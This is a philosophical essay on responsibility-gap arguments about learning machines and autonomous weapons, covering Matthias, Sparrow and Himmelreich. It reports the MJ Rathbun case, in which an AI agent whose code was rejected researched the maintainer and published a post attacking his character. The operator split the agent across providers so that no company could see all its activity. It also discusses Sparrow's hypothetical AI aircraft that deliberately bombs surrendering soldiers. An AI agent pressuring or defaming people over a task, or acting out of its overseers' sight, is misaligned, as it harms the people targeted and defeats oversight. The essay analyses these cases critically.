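# Responsibility-gap arguments and the sense of machine autonomy they need

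## What responsibility requires and what "autonomous" can mean

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to be responsible, but for which no person or machine can fairly be held responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term to describe harms caused by machines that keep learning while in use. Robert Sparrow made a related argument in 2007 about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, credits Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with bringing the argument into public debate. Philosophers and lawyers now raise the same problem about driverless cars and AI agents, which are programs that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision.

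A case from February 2026 shows how the question arises. An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the request. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had gone through his past contributions and used them to portray him as a hypocrite. The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, called it a "social experiment", and apologised. According to The Decoder, the operator claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before it appeared. Shambaugh's own account, copied on the Longterm Wiki, adds that the operator had switched between models from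 several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing, and left the agent running for six days after the post went up.

It is unclear who is responsible for the damage to Shambaugh's name. The operator did not write the post, the model companies each saw only a fragment of the activity, and the agent is a program. The question is also unsettled in law. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that gaps in legal liability remain, especially for model developers.

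### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. The control condition limits a person's responsibility to what was suitably under their control, and the knowledge condition limits it to what they foresaw or should have foreseen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the difference with John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he still seems blameless even though he controlled his finger, because he did not know what he was doing. But his ignorance may be his own fault. If he walked past a sign warning that the button starts the treadmill, most philosophers would say that his ignorance does not excuse him.

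Matthias takes his standard from Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility*, the opening chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*. He quotes their phrase that a person must have control "in a suitable sense", which he takes to mean that the person must know the particular facts surrounding the action, be able to decide freely, and be able to choose among suitable alternatives. This is a stricter standard than theirs. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Precis of Responsibility and Control*, distinguish regulative control, which involves alternative possibilities, from guidance control, which does not, and hold that responsibility requires only guidance control. Matthias also treats knowledge as part of control, while the orthodox view keeps the two separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* attribute the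 orthodox view to Fischer and Ravizza, but list several philosophers who also treat knowledge as part of control. The difference matters because if nobody can predict a machine, its makers plainly lack some knowledge, but whether they also lack control is a separate question, which combining the two conditions obscures.

The people behind a machine act before it does, sometimes years before. Most theories of responsibility deal with such delays by tracing responsibility back to an earlier moment. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, doubts that anyone could explain without tracing why a drunk driver is responsible for running over a pedestrian. Manuel Vargas, whose work Timpe discusses, therefore words the knowledge condition so that the outcome must be reasonably foreseeable "at some suitable prior time". Vargas thinks this creates a problem. In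 his example, Jeff decides at fifteen to become a jerk because jerks seem to do well with girls. He succeeds, and in middle age he is needlessly rude when he lays off long-serving employees. Jeff seems responsible for the rudeness, yet no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs. Timpe argues that the problem is much smaller than Vargas supposes.

Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vargas and Michael Zimmerman require foresight of the very kind of event that occurred, while others, including Fischer, accept a more general belief, such as that someone might get hurt. The maker of a learning machine may meet only the weaker requirement, because almost anybody could have foreseen an injury even if nobody could have foreseen the one that occurred.

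### Blameworthiness, answerability, liability

"Responsible" also has several meanings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press collection, describes a careful scientist who is handling a tube of poison when a fly gets into her eye. She stumbles and breaks the tube, and colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but she does not deserve blame or punishment for them, so she is not blameworthy. She may still be answerable to the families, meaning that she owes them an explanation of what happened. The laboratory might also be liable, meaning that it has a legal duty to pay or bear a penalty. A court could order it to compensate the families even if nobody was at fault.

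In real cases, one of these can be present without another. MJ Rathbun's operator apologised and gave an explanation, as an answerable person does, but denied the facts that would most obviously justify blame. With driverless cars, the hard part is liability. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* that American police and states are still working out how to punish companies such as Waymo and Zoox for their cars' offences.

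Philosophers disagree about how deeply the kinds of responsibility differ. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues for three distinct conceptions. Accountability is the closest to blameworthiness, and attributability concerns the character that an action reveals. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, defends a unified account against him. Participants in the gap debate can leave this disagreement open, but they cannot ignore the differences. Matthias counts a person as responsible if she should be able to explain herself or if others may rightly resent or praise her, and he says in a note that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together. Readers of his paper therefore have to ask, each time he describes a gap, which of these is supposed to be missing.

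### The general form of a gap argument

Himmelreich observes that gap arguments often proceed by elimination. In general form:

1. Someone ought to be responsible for the harm.
2. Each human candidate, whether designer, manufacturer or deployer (the person or body that puts the system to work), fails the control condition or the knowledge condition.
3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible either.
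4. Therefore nobody is responsible, though someone ought to be.

The conclusion of a responsibility-gap argument is that no responsible person exists, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody can find one. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares the weaker situation to stepping in chewing gum, where somebody dropped it and deserves a reprimand but is long gone. The MJ Rathbun affair might have been no more than this until the operator came forward. A gap also differs from the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contributed to a harm that nobody can say how responsible each of them is. Several people were responsible when the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep with the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes.

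Premise 3 relies on the idea of a minimal agent, which acts on beliefs and goals but cannot itself be morally responsible. In Fischer and Ravizza's example, you come home to find a treasured vase in pieces. If a malicious guest smashed it, you will rightly resent them. If your clumsy cat knocked it over, you may be angry and try to train the cat, but it makes no sense to blame it as you would blame the guest. Himmelreich counts autonomous weapons and computer programs, and perhaps companies and other groups, as minimal agents like the cat. He uses "decide" in a thin sense, as when a driverless car decides to stop for a light that is about to turn red. The Cambridge chapter gives one reason not to blame present machines, which is that other people's reactions cannot affect them physically or mentally. Being open to such reactions is not enough for moral responsibility, since a dog feels pain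 and nobody holds it morally responsible.

By Himmelreich's definition, a situation contains a responsibility gap if and only if a merely minimal agent does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A flood creates no gap because a river has no beliefs or goals, and so performs no action for anyone to be responsible for. The comparison with a human alone would not rule floods out, since a person who deliberately drowned a village would be responsible.

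Himmelreich's definition also covers harm done by animals, such as a cat breaking a vase. He admits in a note that it covers animals, and that this raises the question of why responsibility gaps are morally problematic, if they are. He assumes for the sake of argument that they are, at least for autonomous weapons. The admission is serious because the gap argument needs the "ought" of premise 1, which his three conditions do not contain. Matthias describes a case in which nobody is responsible for a loss and nothing is amiss. A technician on Earth steers a rover on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Society bears the cost. A defender of the gap argument has to explain why harm by a machine should trouble us more than the loss of the rover or the vase. For war, Sparrow's answer is that fighting justly requires someone to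 be responsible for the deaths, but other uses of machines need another answer.

### Three senses of "autonomous"

Autonomy enters the argument at premise 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) warns that computer scientists and moral philosophers use the word differently. In computer science it tends to mean that a system can perform complex tasks for long periods with no human in the loop. In moral philosophy an autonomous person acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically their own. Wheeler's chapter *Autonomy*, in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, similarly distinguishes a milder autonomy, where people cede control to a system within some domain, from the full autonomy of an agent with self-generated goals. The gap arguments also require distinguishing unpredictability from autonomy, because a system can be unpredictable without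 being autonomous in either sense.

Operational independence is acting without step-by-step human control. The governor on a steam engine has it because it regulates the engine's speed by itself, though any engineer can predict what it will do and somebody else decides how fast the engine should run. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had much more operational independence. According to Wheeler's summary of the preliminary accident report, the software detected the woman six seconds before impact and classed her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before impact it determined that emergency braking was necessary, but the car had no automatic emergency braking available because the engineers had worried that false alarms would make it behave erratically. The car was driving itself, but people had chosen this limitation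 and knew about it. Operational independence alone therefore does not prevent people from meeting both conditions of responsibility.

Unpredictability of action means that the people behind a system cannot foresee what it will do in a particular case, even if they gave it its goal. It does not require operational independence. Wheeler describes an experiment by Christian Szegedy and colleagues on a network that had learned to sort pictures into cars and not-cars. They altered pictures of cars too slightly for the eye to notice, and the network classified the altered pictures as not-cars. Someone who fed it the pictures one at a time and checked every answer would be just as surprised. Matthias's example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower has both unpredictability and operational independence, but the lift's aim of keeping waiting times short never changes.

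Choice of ends means that a system decides for itself what to aim at, and not only how to reach an aim it was given. Such a system can still be predictable, as a human example shows. Martin Luther, refusing to recant, is supposed to have said "I can do no other", and Timpe quotes Daniel Dennett's remark that Luther was not trying to duck responsibility. Anyone who knew Luther's conscience could have predicted the refusal, but it was still his own. If his judges had locked him up and let him move only with a guard's permission, he would have lost his operational independence but kept his ends.

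The different senses of autonomy threaten different conditions for responsibility. Unpredictability threatens the knowledge condition, and it threatens control only if control includes knowledge or some further argument connects them. Choice of ends threatens the control condition more directly, because a decision about what to pursue that the deployer did not make then comes between the deployer's act and the harm. But the deployer may still have some control. Wheeler, following Dennett, points out that one can sometimes control a self-controlling agent by arranging the circumstances to which it will predictably respond.

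A subgoal is an aim adopted as a means to a given aim, so choosing one falls between choosing a method and choosing an end. Himmelreich imagines a drone whose commander orders it to patrol a region and "engage legitimate targets". The drone mistakes a column of surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. The commander never named that column, so the drone did more than pick a route or a moment to fire. But it targeted the column only because it classed the soldiers as something the order covered, and under a different order the column would have been irrelevant. A drone that decided for itself what the war was for would be far more autonomous.

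MJ Rathbun's blog post may be a subgoal too. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary in which Shambaugh describes an agent "autonomously" trying to shame him into accepting its code. If he is right about the motive, the shaming served a task within the operator's plan to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. A commenter on Schneier's blog objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. That is a fair doubt about the agent's operational independence. The prompt would also help with the question of ends, since it might show that the operator had told the agent to hit back at critics.

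A machine that learns is not necessarily on its way to choosing its ends, and Wheeler's discussion of Margaret Boden helps show this. In 1996 Boden distinguished three aspects of an agent's control over itself. One is how far the agent's past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour. Another is how far those mechanisms arise from within the system rather than from an outside designer. For example, Craig Reynolds's simulated birds form flocks that steer round obstacles, though each bird follows only three simple rules about its neighbours. The third is how far the agent can reflect on its own mechanisms and selectively change them. Each is a matter of degree, and more of any of them means more autonomy.

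Experience shapes the learning lift's behaviour. After a week's conference on the 34th floor, it will have changed where it sends idle cars, and two identical lifts in different buildings will come to behave differently. But neither will have reconsidered whether short waits are worth pursuing. Self-organisation comes no closer to full autonomy, since slime moulds and some chemical reactions have it too. Reflection comes closest, but Wheeler finds that even this falls short, because full autonomy requires an agent to arrive at its own life-plan and then revise it in the light of experience and evidence. A system could thoroughly rewrite its own methods without changing the aim they serve.

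Wheeler thinks a machine could take the further step. He cites Fay Niker and colleagues, who argue that the human brain may take on new values and beliefs by Bayesian inference, the rule for updating the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in. AI has long used such techniques. Wheeler does not settle what would make the resulting plan the machine's own, or whether forming one requires consciousness.

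## Matthias in 2004: machines that keep learning in use

Matthias starts from the way people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. He explains this division in terms of control. The operating manual lists how the machine will respond to each of the operator's actions, so an operator who has it can handle the machine predictably. By supplying the manual, the manufacturer transfers control, and therefore responsibility, to the operator.

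The manual can be unwritten. Matthias observes in a note that nearly everyone knows how to use a candle and what it does. If you burn your house down while using one properly, you are fully responsible. If the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible, because people do not expect candles to explode.

A manual gives the operator conditional knowledge of the form "if you do this, the machine will do that." It does not predict particular events, such as whether a candle will set the curtains on fire on a given evening. With a machine that keeps learning after delivery, the operator loses even the conditional knowledge, because the machine's responses change with its experience, and nobody knows in advance what that experience will be.

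### The lift and three other cases

Matthias's learning lift leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting, which costs a great deal of money. Nothing in the lift has broken. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed the parameters of its own program to suit the building, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented this wait. Engineers may even be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time, but such a proof applies to the long run and not to the executive's wait. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for that wait. He does not discuss the building's owner, who chose to install the lift.

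Matthias also gives three shorter cases. In the first, a Mars rover stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses them to assess new ground. It drives into a hole. The operator gave no such command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision rested on facts the rover gathered after landing. In the second, a program checks for lung cancer cells at sites that have no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but took less care over false alarms, which can cause patients distress and expense. In the third, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible.

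### What the programmer loses

Matthias thinks these cases result from a gradual change in what programmers do. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect, explain and correct every statement, so any error is the programmer's own. A symbolic expert system searches for deductions from stored facts and rules by itself, so its programmer no longer controls the order in which the steps run. Matthias does not regard this as a serious loss, because people can still read and correct the facts and rules.

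A neural network stores what it has learned across a large table of numbers, the weights of its connections, so the programmer can find out how it behaves only by testing it. Tests are less useful when the system uses reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the results of its own trials. As Matthias describes it, such a system keeps learning while in use, so it may no longer behave as it did when tested.

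In genetic programming, a simulated process of evolution produces the program. The designer of an ordinary neural network still decides how it is built and what its inputs and outputs mean, but Matthias thinks genetic programming removes even this minimal control. Mobile agents, such as search-engine crawlers and space vehicles, operate out of their programmer's sight, so the programmer may learn of a problem too late to intervene. By this stage, Matthias writes, the programmer has turned from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms".

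Most of these are losses of knowledge. The maker of a neural network cannot read its weights, but still chooses what to train it on and whether to release it. Mobile agents are different because their programmer loses the ability to step in. Matthias counts knowledge as part of control, so he can describe the whole sequence as a loss of control.

He also argues that a system that learns by trial and error will unavoidably make errors. A lift that always repeated the best response it had found so far would never discover a better one, so a learning lift must sometimes try responses that may turn out worse. Since the traffic in an office tower keeps changing, the trials never end. Engineers usually treat an error as a flaw to remove, but here they have to permit errors so that the system can improve. An error therefore need not mean that somebody was careless. However, a manufacturer who builds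 such a lift knows that it will make mistakes.

### The argument in premises

Matthias's argument can be put as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. To have enough control, a person must be able either to predict how the machine will respond in the situation at hand, or to supervise it and step in.
3. Nobody can predict how a machine that learns in use will respond in a particular situation.
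4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast, has information that people lack, or operates where no expert is available.
5. So in these cases neither the manufacturer, the programmer nor the operator is responsible for what the machine does.
6. Society cannot do without such machines.
7. So, as long as it keeps its traditional ideas of responsibility, society will face harms for which nobody is responsible.

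Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, give a shorter reconstruction that goes straight from the failure to predict to the lack of full control. But Matthias also needs the premise about supervision. He says in a note that the "trivial solution" to the cancer case would be to have a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects this only because the program is meant for places without experts. An unpredictable machine therefore need not create a gap if a competent person checks what it does before any harm results. Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, adds that people often cannot do this because machines may have wider senses, faster processing and perfect memory.

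In 2004 Matthias says only that the gap concerns the human side of the relationship between people and machines. He does not argue that the machine itself cannot be responsible. His 2009 chapter proposes five criteria for responsibility in a purely legal sense.

### Why the argument does not need machines with their own ends

People set the aim of every machine in these cases. The rover is supposed to cross the ground safely, the lift to keep waits short, and the cancer program to pick out diseased cells. The robot dog comes closest to having a goal of its own, since nobody told it to save its battery. But its makers intended it to adjust its gait to improve its overall performance, and saving the battery is a subgoal of that. Matthias describes autonomous agents as serving a certain, often quite narrow, purpose. Even simulated evolution needs somebody to define success. In his example of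 programs that evolve to get through a maze, the simulation deletes candidates that hit the walls too often.

A learning lift controller tested in simulation shows how much people decide before the learning starts. Crites and Barto, in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, considered several aims, including the shortest average wait and the smallest share of passengers who wait more than a minute. They chose to minimise the sum of the squared waiting times, because this keeps waits short while encouraging fair service. Squaring gives long waits much more weight, so a single wait of half an hour counts as much as 14,400 waits of fifteen seconds. They also imposed rules that learning could not change. For example, a car could not pass a floor where a passenger wanted to get out. The only real choice left for the controller to learn was whether each car should stop at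 the next floor or continue past it. A manufacturer worried about very long waits could add a rule that some car must answer every call within five minutes.

Changing one feature of the lift at a time shows which sense of autonomy matters. Suppose that it chose its own aims but that its manufacturer could foresee everything it would do. Premise 3 would be false, and the argument would fail. If instead its aim stays fixed and its behaviour is unpredictable and unsupervised, the argument works as well as it ever did. Others also read Matthias as arguing from unpredictability. *The Accountability Horizon*, a 2026 paper on governing groups of people and AI agents, takes his claim to be that predicting the machine is impossible in principle. (*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places him among the "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be resolved.)

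The argument may not need learning in use, although the lift and the rover both depend on it. Matthias does not say that the cancer program changes after delivery. Its diagnoses are a problem because they can be wrong and nobody on the spot can check them. This affects how far the argument applies today, when most systems do not learn in use. *Position* (2026) observes that agents trained by reinforcement learning typically stop learning once they are deployed. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) says that under the dominant approach to language models, a deployed model gains nothing from its interactions with users. Both papers argue for changing this.

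If a system no longer changes, its developer can test the same version customers will use. But its weights are still unreadable, and users will put it in situations that nobody tested. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) therefore applies the argument to current AI agents, on the ground that their developers cannot foresee what they will do.

### Does responsibility require a guarantee?

Matthias concedes in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type if the manual did not properly advertise their dangers. He calls this "a different point" from responsibility for the executive's wait. But selling the lift is the kind of earlier choice to which people trace responsibility for a later harm. If a manufacturer knows that its lifts sometimes strand people and conceals this, it is to blame for the stranding as well as the concealment, much as a drunk driver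 is to blame for the accident as well as the drinking. Gong (2025) would assign responsibility primarily to people whose voluntary actions made a situation uncontrolled and who expected to benefit from those actions. That description fits the seller of a learning lift. Responsibility for known risks later became a leading reply to gap arguments.

Suppose instead that the manual includes a warning that the lift learns and will occasionally keep someone waiting for a very long time. By Matthias's account of the candle, the long wait is now part of the machine's normal behaviour, and responsibility for it should pass to the owner. He could reply that the warning gives the owner no control over the long wait, because the owner still cannot tell when it will come. But the owner can install an override, keep the stairs open or buy another lift.

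In a note, Matthias grants that manufacturers can predict the behavior of learning machines statistically. They might know, for example, that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance. But he says such a figure is no guarantee against errors, and is therefore "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

This sets the standard too high. People hold each other responsible even though hardly anyone can be certain what their actions will lead to. Someone who drives home drunk does not know that they will hit a pedestrian, and may well not hit anyone. The owner of the candle could not have predicted the fire in detail, yet Matthias holds them fully responsible for it.

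Fischer, who co-wrote the theory that inspired Matthias's account of control, does not support him either. In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) distinguish three levels of detail at which the teenage Jeff, in Vargas's example, might have foreseen his later rudeness to the employees he laid off. Jeff could not have foreseen that he would fire those employees on that day in that manner, and he could not reasonably be expected to foresee firing anybody. But he could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly because of the character he was acquiring, and they think this is enough foresight for responsibility. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, takes a similar view. According to Owen (2009), it requires that the kind of harm, the kind of hazard and the kind of person harmed be foreseeable.

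All of Matthias's cases meet this looser standard. Anyone who builds a lift that experiments with its responses can foresee that somebody will wait a very long time. Builders can also foresee that a rover may fall into a hole, and that a heavy toy running around a flat may knock over a child. In the cancer case, the designers foresaw the false alarms and accepted them in order to miss fewer cancers.

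A better objection to relying on statistics comes from the theory of machine learning. Marino and Tamburrini discuss "probably approximately correct" learning, a framework that defines when a program can reliably learn a rule from examples. For any error rate ε and probability δ, however small, the program must learn, with a reasonable amount of computation and with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases. The guarantee assumes that the examples come from one fixed probability distribution, an assumption that fails if a conference changes the traffic in the building. Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee limits only how often the program makes mistakes, and Marino and Tamburrini point out that the rare mistakes could be disastrous.

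Testing does not fully solve the problem. Engineers commonly test a trained system on examples it did not see in training, but good results mean little if those examples do not resemble what the system will encounter in use.

The 97% figure has the same weakness, since it does not describe what the other 3% of lifts do. If the manufacturer had no idea what sort of failure to expect, it could fail the knowledge condition even on Fischer and Tognazzini's standard. Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that can cause harms of a kind nobody had reason to expect, but he gives no example of one. The MJ Rathbun affair is a better candidate than any of his cases. A person who sets an agent to improve open-source software might expect bad code, but would be less likely to expect an attack on a maintainer's character.

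Marino and Tamburrini accept that control may be necessary for moral responsibility, but deny that it is necessary for every just assignment of responsibility. Parents sometimes have to answer for damage their children cause, and producers for harm to workers or customers, even when nobody can trace a clear causal chain back to them. This follows the old principle that whoever takes the profits should also bear the costs. If Marino and Tamburrini are right, a lack of control might leave nobody to blame for the executive's wait, but a court could still make somebody pay for it. Because Matthias conflates moral and legal responsibility, he moves too quickly from a gap in blame to a threat to the foundations of legal liability.

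### Could society do without these machines?

Premise 6 is meant to answer the objection that we could stop using machines that nobody can control. Matthias argues that traffic control, planetary exploration and automated medical diagnosis are too complex for machines with fixed programs, and that most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone. The premise also supports a defence of the seller of the lift, since Matthias follows his concession by adding that there might not have been a safe alternative to sell.

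For lifts, the evidence is against him. Crites and Barto compared their learning controller with several others in a simulated ten-storey building with four lifts. When all the passengers were travelling down, average waits were as follows:

| Controller | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Learning controller, better of two versions | 14.7 seconds |
| Elaborate controllers without learning, hard to run in real time | 15.1 to 16.0 seconds |
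| Simple fixed rule favouring the highest floor with people waiting | 16.8 seconds |
| Fixed rule similar to those in many real lifts | 21.4 seconds |

Learning was the best method, but it saved only about two seconds over the simple rule. The controller learned by trial and error in 60,000 hours of simulated time, which took four days on a workstation, so it did not have to practise on real passengers. It still had the shortest average waits when the researchers added upward traffic, which was absent from its training. A tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts, Matthias's example, would be harder to manage, and learning might save more time there. Even so, a society could choose to accept the inconvenience of slower lifts.

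The premise is more plausible for the cancer program, because patients in a remote area might otherwise get no diagnosis. It is least plausible for the robot dog. Matthias would need to defend it separately for each use, but he offers only a general claim about what citizens will accept.

Even if a machine is necessary, it does not follow that nobody is responsible for what it does. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, points out that a society that decides to use machines nobody can understand or control must still decide whether to accept that nobody answers for them, and it could refuse. The responsibility-gap argument treats these two decisions as one. Johnson also objects to the idea that technology develops along a path of its own. Engineers, funders, regulators and the public all influence what gets built, so a gap will open only if people choose to allow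 it.

Necessity can even be a reason to think there is no gap. If a health service needs the cancer program, tests it carefully and warns patients about false alarms, then perhaps nobody deserves blame for a false alarm, because nobody did anything wrong. In that case there is no gap, because a gap requires that somebody ought to be responsible. The people who chose the program would still owe the patient an explanation. Matthias comes close to this view when he says of the cancer program that society has decided to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

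Matthias has since put more weight on human choices. In an interview for the Irish Times article *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he said the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss" and that we keep adopting AI that works in ways we cannot predict. But he also said AI is "not our main problem", and complained about Apple's tax dispute and chemical companies that keep producing pollutants. Those complaints concern organisations that escape the consequences of what they do, whereas in his 2004 cases he thought there was nobody to hold responsible.

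## Sparrow in 2007: weapons that choose their targets

The lift, the rover and the robot dog in Matthias's paper do harm by accident, but in *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled their wish to surrender. Himmelreich's drone mistook surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets, but Sparrow stipulates that this aircraft makes no mistake. It knows the situation and the likely consequences, and it has reasons for the attack. It might have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it might want to frighten other enemy troops, test its weapons, or avenge robots that the enemy recently destroyed. None of these reasons would justify the killing, and a human pilot who did the same would be charged with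 war crimes.

Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial. He considers the programmer, the officer who ordered the weapon's use and the machine itself, and finds serious problems with each. He concludes that using such weapons in war would be unethical.

### Why someone must be responsible for the deaths

Sparrow argues that a basic condition of fighting a just war is that we can hold someone responsible for the enemies who die in it, and especially for civilian deaths. He places this condition within *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that covers how people may fight rather than when they may go to war. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Rules of war, such as the rule that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, also presuppose that somebody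 is responsible for each attack. If nobody could identify war criminals, nobody could prosecute them, and wars would probably become more brutal.

Unlike Matthias's argument, this premise gives a reason why somebody ought to be responsible, but Sparrow's grounds for it support two different kinds of responsibility. The relatives want an explanation, which an officer could owe them without deserving blame, whereas a prosecution needs somebody who deserves punishment. Sparrow does not separate the two, but he clearly has punishment in mind when he discusses the machine.

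Sparrow makes an exception for accidents, since he regards it as regrettable but inevitable that nobody is responsible for some deaths in war. He considers a means of fighting unethical when it is "typically impossible" to hold individuals responsible for the casualties. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, since nobody decides whom they will kill.

Sparrow's exception for accidents makes his task harder. If an autonomous weapon nearly always attacks the targets its commander wants and very rarely kills anyone else, a responsibility gap that covered only the errors would look much like the accidents he tolerates. To condemn the weapon, he must show that the gap covers most of the deaths it causes, including those of legitimate targets.

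Sparrow grants that armies could avoid the problem for a while by having a person approve each attack, but he expects them to give this up. Air combat may soon leave less time for a decision than a human needs, and enemies can jam or destroy the links between a weapon and its operator. Once one country has weapons that do not need approval, the others will have a strong incentive to follow. Approval may not be enough anyway, because a pilot who fires at an icon marked as hostile is relying on the computer that marked it.

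### What he means by "autonomous"

Sparrow uses the word "autonomy" in more than one sense. He says it often means only that a weapon can act without immediate human control, like a "fire and forget" missile that pursues its target after launch. He thinks this operational independence raises no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons.

Sparrow expects the next generation of weapons to follow rules that people have programmed, but he thinks nobody will be able to predict what they do in important circumstances. He says their behavior will not be random, because they will act for reasons that depend on their own "desires", "beliefs" and "values" (the quotation marks are his), and they will revise their beliefs as they learn. This description combines unpredictable behavior with something closer to agency.

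Sparrow holds that an autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its ends. A fully autonomous agent has also chosen those ends by reasoning from its own past experience. He claims that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. In a note he calls this an oversimplification, because other people may share responsibility by assisting the agent or by creating the circumstances in which it acts. But he maintains that autonomous agents author their own actions, so we cannot attribute those actions to anyone else.

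Sparrow claims that the more autonomous weapons are, the less responsible their programmers and commanders can be. He does not say how autonomous real weapons are or will become.

### The programmer

Presumably nobody wanted the weapon to bomb prisoners. Sparrow thinks it would be fair to blame the people who designed or programmed it only if they had been negligent, and he gives two reasons why they might not have been. The manufacturer may have warned buyers that the weapon can attack the wrong targets, in which case the people who send it into battle anyway take on the responsibility. More importantly, a weapon that learns may act on its experience as much as on its original program. At some point, he argues, we can no longer hold the programmers responsible for outcomes "they could neither control nor predict".

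The warning passes responsibility to the officer, as an operating manual does in Matthias's account, so it does not create a gap. The argument from learning is close to Matthias's and has the same weakness, since the programmers may know that the weapon will sometimes attack the wrong people.

Sparrow compares the programmers with parents, whom we do not hold responsible for what their children do after leaving home. But we excuse those parents because their grown children can answer for themselves, not because the children are unpredictable. Even if a mother knows that her adult son will drive too fast, the speeding is his fault. Sparrow denies that the weapon can answer for itself. A central issue in later replies was what it takes for blame to pass from one agent to another.

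### The commanding officer

According to Sparrow, armies prefer to hold the officer responsible, and artillery is a precedent. When a shell lands off target and kills someone, the officer who decided to fire remains responsible, because that decision included accepting the risk. Sparrow concedes that the same reasoning may apply to autonomous weapons if their autonomy "merely consists" in the fact that nobody can always reliably predict their actions.

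The artillery officer cannot foresee which shell will go astray or whom it will kill, but is still responsible. If, as Sparrow concedes, the same is true of weapons that are merely unpredictable, then unpredictability alone does not create a responsibility gap, and Matthias's argument needs another premise.

Sparrow replies that there must be more to autonomy than unpredictability. People call autonomous weapons "smart" and expect them to hit the intended target more reliably than ordinary ones. If autonomy were only unpredictability, making a weapon more autonomous would make it less reliable. He says the distinguishing feature of autonomous weapons is their capacity to choose their own targets.

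This is a good reason to separate autonomy from unpredictability, but it does not show that autonomy excuses the officer. Sparrow says that a weapon's orders influence its actions without determining them, so it could always attack the wrong target, even if it seldom does. He admits that this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious". But an order to fire a gun does not determine where the shell lands either, since the wind also affects it. The difference must be that the weapon itself chooses whom to attack, whereas where the shell lands is a matter of chance. Sparrow's case for excusing the officer therefore depends on the machines "really choosing their own targets".

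In Sparrow's view, a weapon that really chose its targets would relieve the officer of responsibility for all the deaths it caused, lawful and unlawful. His argument needs a responsibility gap that large. Unpredictability would leave a smaller gap, because it could excuse the officer only for unintended deaths.

However, one of Sparrow's notes counts against his argument. He says there that we hold the user of a weapon of mass destruction responsible for everyone it kills because the user could expect civilians to die and there is no other plausible candidate. He adds that perhaps neither is true of an autonomous weapon. But he has already excused the programmers and goes on to excuse the machine, so by his own reasoning there is no plausible candidate other than the user.

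### The machine

Sparrow argues that to hold someone morally responsible is to regard them as an appropriate target of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward. A criminal who escapes punishment can still be guilty, because punishment would be appropriate. But if we cannot imagine punishing a machine, it makes no sense to call it guilty.

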